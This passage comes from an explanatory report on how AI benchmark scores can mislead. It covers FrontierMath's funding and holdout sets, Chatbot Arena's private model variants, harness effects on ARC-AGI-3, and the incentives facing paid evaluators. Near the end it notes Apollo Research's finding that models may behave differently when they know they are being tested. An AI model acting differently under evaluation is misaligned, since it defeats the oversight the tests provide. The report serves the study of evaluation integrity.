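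The verbal promise ruled out training on the problems but not hill climbing. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. That may well be true, and OpenAI had little time to use the data that way between the problems' completion and the announcement. But outsiders could not check his statement, and Epoch had no written term to enforce.

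In a June 2025 post, Sevilla set a new policy under which Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access, tell all contributors who was paying, and name the funders whenever it released a benchmark. The earlier arrangement hurt OpenAI too, because its exclusive access had, as Sevilla acknowledged, "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results, even if those results were accurate.

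### What the holdout can detect

Epoch's main safeguard is a holdout set of 50 problems. OpenAI receives the problem statements but not the solutions. Besiroglu described the set in January 2025 as though it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's o3 score was accurate, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

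OpenAI later paid for a harder group of problems, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what the company could see by then. Of the 290 unpublished problems in the original Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had every statement and 237 solutions. Of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, it had 28 with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely. Withholding whole problems protects the test better than withholding only solutions, because a developer that has a problem's statement can hire a mathematician to solve it.

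If OpenAI's models had benefited from access, they should do better on the problems the company holds than on the others. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 problems in the smaller group, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. The holdout could reveal memorised answers, but could easily miss a few points gained by hill climbing.

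The Tier 4 results point the other way. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI holds and 10 of the 20 withheld from OpenAI, which Epoch summarised as "no evidence of over-fitting". That summary is fair, but the comparison has a limit. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about three times in a hundred, so the withheld problems are probably easier. In that case, the comparison could hide a modest advantage from OpenAI's access to the other 28. A better check would use a model from a rival that has access to neither group. If that model shows the same gap, the gap comes from the problems and not from OpenAI's access.

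### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch tested it. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports a result of about 10%, published on 18 April. In August, OpenAI gave another figure, 15.8%, in a table in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*.

| | December 2024 | April 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Epoch AI | OpenAI |
| Model | Pre-release o3 | Released o3 | o3 at high reasoning effort |
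| Problems | 180, by Epoch's account | 290 | Not given in the table |
| Settings | "Aggressive" computing power | Python tool, limit of about 100,000 tokens | Python tool only |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% | 15.8% |

OpenAI may have trained the December model on problems it owned, but several other explanations also fit. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the released o3 was a different model from the one shown in December, with less test-time compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers) and some tuning for chat and other products. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", a phrase quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

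Limits in Epoch's own test may also have lowered the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised its token budget tenfold, to a million, in November 2025 because models kept running out. It also suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems.

The change of problems cannot account for the whole drop. The December model's 25% of 180 problems is 45, while the released o3's 10% of 290 is 29. If the larger set kept most of the older problems, as seems likely, the released o3 must have failed some that the December model solved, however hard the new ones were. Luck does not explain the drop either, since a model that solves 10% of such problems on average would normally score between about 7% and 14% on a set of 290.

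Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's December announcement had included two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He did not know what the higher score meant, but suggested some combination of extreme computing power, tools, a stronger harness and a majority vote over several attempts. The released model's 10% is close to the lower score OpenAI had already published, but the headlines used the higher one. OpenAI's announcement for o3-mini, a smaller model, also had one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, and Epoch measured 11%.

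Scores showed a similar drop on ARC-AGI-1, a test that OpenAI did not own. The December model scored 76% at its lower computing setting and 88% at the higher one, while the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the December model had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which complicates the comparison. Still, the drop shows that a gap of this kind can occur even when a company doesn't own the questions.

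On this evidence, the differences in model and settings probably explain most of the gap. The figures don't specifically indicate misuse, but they don't rule it out. Epoch had no part in the December run and tested a different model in April, so OpenAI is still the only source for the 25.2%.

### Other owners, other stakes

OpenAI also makes tests entirely by itself. *GDPval* (2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, along with an automated grader that runs on its own website. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes in *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* that paying so many experts would be prohibitively expensive for almost anyone else. It adds that OpenAI's researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for human graders.

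For the main results, experts compared AI work with human work without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better than OpenAI's GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. OpenAI published a result that favored a rival, so it did not simply rig the test. But it still chose the occupations and the grading method, and outsiders cannot examine the other 1,100 tasks. Publishing those tasks would let outsiders check them, but every developer could then train on them.

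Scale AI sells training data to AI developers. It also made SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and co-made Humanity's Last Exam, so its tests rank the models of companies that may buy its data. Meta, which builds its own models, owns part of Scale. These ties don't show that Scale has favoured anyone. But it matters whether the staff who prepare data for customers can see the unpublished questions, because training on closely similar data would raise a customer's score even if the questions never leaked.

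Philanthropic funding can replace payment from AI developers, but it does not remove every financial interest. Epoch AI's *Our funding* says that the foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, and that the donor Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for improvements to the original FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, so losing this donor could seriously damage the organisation. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, and its test results could in principle move the prices of those stocks.

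Epoch applied its new policy to Open Problems, which launched in July 2026 and which Epoch alone owns. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve these problems, so there is no answer key to leak, and a program called a verifier checks whether a proposed solution works. (The older test has less left to measure, since Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists a best score of 100% on Tier 4, in a version that Epoch corrected in June 2026.) Any party may buy access to the verifiers, but only OpenAI had done so at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Offering everyone the same terms therefore did not produce equal access. A buyer can also run a verifier as often as it likes, and that feedback makes hill climbing possible.

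Government institutes carried out the 2025 joint testing exercise in which Kenya's institute took part, so public money paid for at least part of it. A government institute has no model to sell, but ministers may still want the national industry to look good.

Members of a consortium share the cost of a benchmark and can monitor one another. Some members of MLCommons, for example, make the products it tests. Rivals in such a group have reason to object if one of them tries to bias a test in its own favor, but they may all accept an easy test.

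In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, from universities including Harvard and Stanford, tried a version without industry members. Their challenge, First Proof, had ten unpublished research problems, and the solutions were encrypted until 13 February so no developer could have trained on them. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI published its attempts the next day and soon said at least six were probably right, though mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of those. The final verdict depended on peer review, which had no announced timetable. A test like this can be used only once, because the answers are now public.

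### Terms that protect a test

These cases suggest that a test maker should get a few terms in writing before accepting a developer's money. The contracts are rarely public, so readers usually have to infer from the test maker's publications which terms are missing.

| Term | What it prevents | Signs that it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The test maker owns the questions, or may show them to outside reviewers without the funder's consent | A funder blocking scrutiny of the answer key | No outside expert reports having checked the questions |
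| The test maker may name the funder at once, and tells every question writer | Hidden sponsorship | The funder's name first appears in a later version of the paper |
| Every developer gets the same access | One company hill climbing while its rivals cannot | The makers call the test "private" without listing who holds the questions |
| A holdout set covers questions as well as answers, and is ready before the first score | Memorised answers passing for ability | No size or date for the holdout set, and no separate score on it |
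| A written ban covers both training and test runs during development | A promise that nobody can enforce | The makers mention an "understanding", or a ban on training alone |
| The test maker may publish every result | Bad scores disappearing | No statement about who approves publication |

When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, xAI paid for the test and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and states that it publishes all results "regardless of performance".

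Disclosure also has to reach people who never visit the test maker's website. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reproduces Epoch's scores and its notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In December 2024, a reader who compared versions of the FrontierMath paper could have seen that OpenAI's name had been added, but could not have learned who owned the questions until January 2025.

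## Setting the test conditions and choosing which scores to publish

Even without cheating, a test with good questions that no developer has seen can give a misleading score if someone with a stake in the result sets the conditions or decides which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, the dispute was about scores that companies kept private. On ARC-AGI-3, it was about the harness, because one model received two very different scores on the same day.

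### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types in a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. Because visitors make up the questions, there is no answer key to leak.

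Counting wins would be unfair, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

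Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the leader's chance to 64%, and a 17-point lead raises it to only 52%. Arena's software estimates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Each rating also has a standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and true ratings. For a model facing equally strong opponents, it is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

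### The best of many scores

Publishing only the highest score from several versions of a model inflates the result on Arena, just as it would on FrontierMath. Suppose a company tests ten versions, each with a true rating of 1,300, and each receives 3,000 votes. The highest score is typically about 1.5 standard errors above the true rating, so a company that publishes only that score will report about 1,310. With 27 versions, the highest score is typically about two standard errors above the true rating, and the company will report about 1,313.

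| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 3,000 votes each | In points, after 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 14 | 25 |

Every vote behind the published score is real. The score misleads because readers take it for the result of one attempt.

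In practice, the versions will also differ in quality. If the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best published score will be about 42 points above the average version's true rating. About 38 of those points will be real, because the company has found a version that voters like better. The other four come from luck and will fade as new votes come in. Arena and its critics disagree about whether the 38 points are a problem.

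### Meta's 27 private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena leaves unreleased models out of the data it publishes, so the team also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, usually identifying the two models by asking them who they were. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

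These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the team could not identify 14 models. The three months also coincided with Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so companies with no launch coming up may look more restrained than they usually are.

To measure how much private testing can help, the team submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies shows how far luck alone can move a model up the ranking. The larger gap between the 32B versions probably includes a real difference in quality, but one pair is not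 enough to establish how much versions usually differ.

Arena also decides how often each model appears. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34% of the battles in the sample, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI got above about 3%. Singh and colleagues' objection to Arena also applies to this comparison, because each figure is the highest of many daily rates and Google and OpenAI had more models to pick from, but luck could hardly explain a tenfold gap.

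Appearing more often gives developers more data, because they receive the questions that visitors put to their models. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. To test the effect of this data, the team trained three copies of a Cohere model with different amounts of it. On 500 difficult Arena questions, with a language model as the judge, the copy trained without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, while the copy whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, a general knowledge test (66.5% and 65.9%), which suggests that the Arena data taught the model little beyond how to please Arena's judges.

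Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on the questions people asked while it was active. When the team simulated four models and a changing mix of questions, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the ranking.

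Eight of the 13 authors worked at the AI company Cohere and another worked at the Allen Institute, both of which submit models to Arena. They disclose that the study began after they noticed Arena showing one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. Their stake is a good reason to check their numbers, and Arena, which had at least as much to lose, checked them.

### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and puts the figure at 40.9%. It explains that the lower figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences restrict their use. Singh and colleagues' paper now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together, so the two sides no longer disagree much about the total.

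Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree more about how much a company gains by picking its best version. The paper by Singh and colleagues gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in others. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, correctly objects that the simulation draws random numbers from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues chose, and that this width determines the result. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and nobody has shown that they do.

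Arena ran its own simulation and found that picking the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes each, raised the score by about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table above. But it simulated identical variants, the case where picking the best helps least. Arena holds the scores of the private variants that companies have tested, so it could have published how much they differed.

Arena also argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. If testing before release helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, it told its critics, "that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported. This defence is fair for readers who want to know which model Arena's visitors prefer, but weaker for those who take the ranking as a measure of general ability or assume that the model on the leaderboard is the one on sale.

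Meta had just shown how that assumption can fail. In April 2025 its "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users then found that the public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the voting. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The word "experimental" in the name did not tell readers that Meta had tuned the model for this particular test.

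Arena said that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January. It said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised that a future version would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. Smaller laboratories may well not have known that they could.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena had not dealt with cherry-picking. Arena had answered that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but a company that sees its private scores first can use them to decide which model to release. Willison wanted a footnote on each top model listing the number of variants the company had tested and the other variants' scores.

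### Arena's new rules and its customers

The April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopts some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for.

| Request from Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer receives private scores, and it may withdraw a variant during the test |
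| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new or leading public models |
| List every retired model | A public list |

To prevent another case like Maverick, Arena now also requires a company that wants a model ranked shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the ranked and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

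A score from anonymous testing now counts as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in after release, though the rules don't specify how many. Fresh votes reduce the part of the score that is due to luck, but how quickly depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. If it pools 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, a 13-point inflation falls to about 6 points. Counting only the new votes would remove the inflation at once.

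When Arena became a company in 2025, it promised that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". That September it began selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that this service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers, so Arena now earns revenue from companies it ranks.

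These reports contain no sign that money has influenced a rating, and outsiders can check much of Arena's work because it publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. The conflict of interest is easier to see in Arena's rules, which neither limit private variants nor require publication of every score. Both measures would mostly restrict the large laboratories, which are also the most likely buyers of evaluations.

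Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in September 2026 Arena changed its steerability score, which had measured whether a model fixes a mistake after a user corrects it. The new version also gives credit for getting things right the first time. That seems sensible, since a model that made more mistakes used to get more chances to score. Arena says the old version undervalued the newest frontier models, so the change also helps the companies that make them. Arena publishes its reasons and plans to release recalculated past scores, which would let sceptics compare them with the originals.

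### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Some of Arena's coding entries now list a harness as well as a model, for example "codex-harness", named after OpenAI's coding tool. The harness matters even more in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where a model chooses hundreds of actions in sequence and what it remembers between them depends on the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes its investigation in summer 2026 into why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. Its staff found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work the game out again from a list of its past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

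OpenAI reran the benchmark's public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history where the official harness would cut it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The explanation is convincing, but OpenAI looked into the harness because the score was low. A developer has little reason to investigate conditions that inflate its model's score, like the hypothetical chemistry company that rechecked only its wrong answers.

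When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on its unpublished semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The costs are at retail prices.

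| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The percentages compare the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, rather than simply giving the share of games won. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed each level. It is fairly demanding, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

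The case for the Standard harness is that it treats all companies alike, so a difference in score reflects the models and not the skill of the engineers around them. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The case for the adapter is that OpenAI trains and sells its models with these settings on. The people who set the baseline could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so discarding the model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage they did not have. However, ARC Prize cannot read the stored reasoning, so it cannot check what the model carries from one move to the next.

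Both arguments hold because they address different questions. The 62.7% score may be more useful to someone choosing between two companies' models for their own software, especially if they do not plan to use OpenAI's memory features, while the 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can do when used as its maker intends.

Comparing scores from different harnesses answers neither question. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes harnesses, and admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage repeated it. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

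Live Science's description of the adapter as "inaccessible to rival developers" is misleading, because any programmer who uses OpenAI's models can switch on the two settings. A rival could not run its own model through OpenAI's system, but ARC Prize's rules allow adapters built on other companies' memory features.

Scores also vary with the harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The vendor was reporting on its own product, and the figure presumably comes from the public games, which anyone can study beforehand. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the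 joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no such help.

### Choosing among the runs

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. In the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). A little reasoning may have hurt its performance, or one of the runs may have been unusual, but one run at each level is not enough to tell which. The error on the 62.7% score is unknown for the same reason.

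OpenAI's 99.9% is also the best of six adapter scores. The Next Web reported that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the score from the maximum-effort run. The published post used the score from the high-effort run. The 1.3-point difference hardly matters here, but choosing the highest of six runs could matter a great deal on a test where scores vary more.

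Other figures in the post changed after publication. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it states false things as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. A company that publishes a comparison table also sets the test conditions for its competitors' models, and has less reason to look for the settings that suit them.

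Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, call rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more charitable explanation, that versions, settings and grading often keep changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Readers could then judge each revision without guessing at the motive. In an earlier and more serious case, Meta "fudged" Llama 4's results, according to Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time.

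### ARC Prize as a certifier

ARC Prize publishes a testing policy with detailed rules for its own conduct. It runs the tests itself, publishes the testing software, and posts replays of games so anyone can watch what a model did. The semi-private games still pass through the developer's servers during a test, so ARC Prize requires the developer to agree to keep no data. It also checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games.

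ARC Prize's donors include AI laboratories, which also give it free computing credits. It names its donors and promises that they get no early access to hidden games and no influence over methods or timing. The twelve Astra runs would have cost about $358,000 at retail prices, which shows why it needs such support. Its policy also limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve exceeded that. ARC Prize may have had good reasons to make an exception for a major model, but a smaller developer could fairly ask for the same exception.

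Staff and board members must disclose any personal interest in a laboratory whose models ARC Prize tests, and stay out of decisions about that laboratory. As written, the rule does not cover interests in those laboratories' competitors. François Chollet, for example, gave the Astra report an early review, although his company, Ndea, would if anything benefit from a low score for Astra. The report still calls the results "a major milestone worth celebrating".

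Three professors from New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and Columbia University sit on an independent panel that reviews the methods but not each result. ARC Prize must publish a public model's results within 30 days of finishing the test, whatever the sponsors want. For an unreleased model, the 30 days start only at release, so a version that is never released may never get a public score. That leaves some room for the selection seen on Arena, though ARC Prize tells developers that it will not serve as a tool for repeated testing during development.

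ARC Prize's "Verified" badge means that ARC Prize ran the test and got the score. It has no graded assurance levels like those auditors use, and it doesn't confirm the AGI claims that OpenAI's president made for Astra. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It built the games to find places where AI falls short of that, so a low score reveals a gap between AI and people, but a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and each action has a predictable effect. Much of what people learn to do, such as running a business or raising a child, has none of these features. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself.

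### What a published score must state

The publisher of a score should give readers enough detail to repeat the test and to know what was left out. That includes the exact version of the model, whether the public can use it, who ran the test and on which questions. The publisher should also describe the harness, including the tools and memory available to the model. It should report the score with its margin of error, the number of versions, settings and runs the company tried, and the range of their results. Rivals' scores should come from the same conditions, or the publisher should state that they don't. If a figure later changes, the publisher should give the date and the reason.

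A developer could disclose how it chose an Arena rating in two sentences: "This model scored 1,313, plus or minus 12, after 3,000 votes. It was the best of 27 versions we tested privately, which averaged 1,300."

The Astra claim would need slightly more detail, such as "In ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% to 99.9% with an adapter that keeps its private reasoning, and 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Each figure comes from one run at one of six effort settings." All of Astra's figures were public on launch day because ARC Prize had published its full table.

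## Choosing and paying an outside evaluator

ARC Prize could publish all of Astra's scores because its own policy, not OpenAI, determines what it publishes. Many outside evaluators have less freedom. The developer usually picks them, and may also pay their fee, supply the model access and free credits their work depends on, and decide whether to invite them back for the next model.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with bad news has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Formosa Deportiva carries the CNBC article as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even an unpaid evaluator still needs access to the developer's next model.

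AI evaluation is too young and too small for a controlled comparison of chosen and assigned evaluators. Economists have run one on pollution auditors.

### An experiment in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator.

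The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping the measurements.

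The economists picked about half of 473 plants at random and required each to use an auditor assigned by lottery, while the other plants went on hiring their own. Each assigned auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Technicians from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the economists used these back-checks to set the auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

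When plants hired their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they probably attract less attention than a very low reading would. The new arrangement cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

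Audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant could not dismiss them and somebody was checking, and this was not simply because the new arrangement attracted better auditors. Of the 34 firms working in the second year, 15 had plants in both groups, and the difference remains when the economists compare each firm's work in one group with its own work in the other.

The economists introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked, and a lottery does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The economists raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether polluters would have paid into it. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

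Auditing would certainly be harder in AI. In Gujarat, a second crew could measure the same pipe ten days later and compare the two numbers, but two evaluators testing whether a model would deceive its developers may not agree on what to measure. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and the authorities could cut off a plant's water and electricity if it submitted no audit. The leading AI companies choose from a much smaller group of evaluators and can mostly still turn them away. The Gujarat auditors seem to have made up some of their readings, though, and nothing comparable has come to light among AI evaluators.

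Other features of the Gujarat audits carry over to AI fairly well. Plants knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on the day. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found with OpenAI that models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. More importantly, auditors in Gujarat already faced rotation, workload limits and the threat of losing their licences, and people now propose similar rules for AI auditors. At the plants where these rules were in force, 29% of audits were false.

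Evidence from drug trials is weaker, but it concerns a kind of bias that seems more likely in AI. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with others. The sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often, though they did about as well on the usual checks of method. Some of this difference may not be bias, since companies may sponsor the products most likely to work. The rest probably comes from choices such as which rival drug to compare against and which results to publish, and a back-check of the numbers would miss this bias.

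The size of the evaluator's financial stake may matter too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

### Who tests AI models, and who pays them

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR acknowledges in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts access and free tokens from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of its work seems to depend on that access. Its list of past work includes 15 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, and it did 12 of them in partnership with the developer.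 The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, so METR didn't need their permission.

By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work. Apollo has also received philanthropic support, including a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and setting up a product team (Apollo Research, 2026). It now offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. This gives it an incentive that runs against the usual one, since alarming findings about agents would help to sell the tool. Apollo has also been willing to withhold an opinion,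 and its *Scheming research* records that it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, and SecureBio, whose virology test OpenAI used on GPT-5, are non-profits. Epoch AI will let a developer pay for a test if Epoch keeps the right to publish, as its work on Grok 4 showed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) mainly studies how audits should work. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years at OpenAI, and Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports or has supported AVERI, Apollo and Epoch. This makes them less dependent on the AI companies but leaves several evaluators exposed if that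 donor changes its mind.

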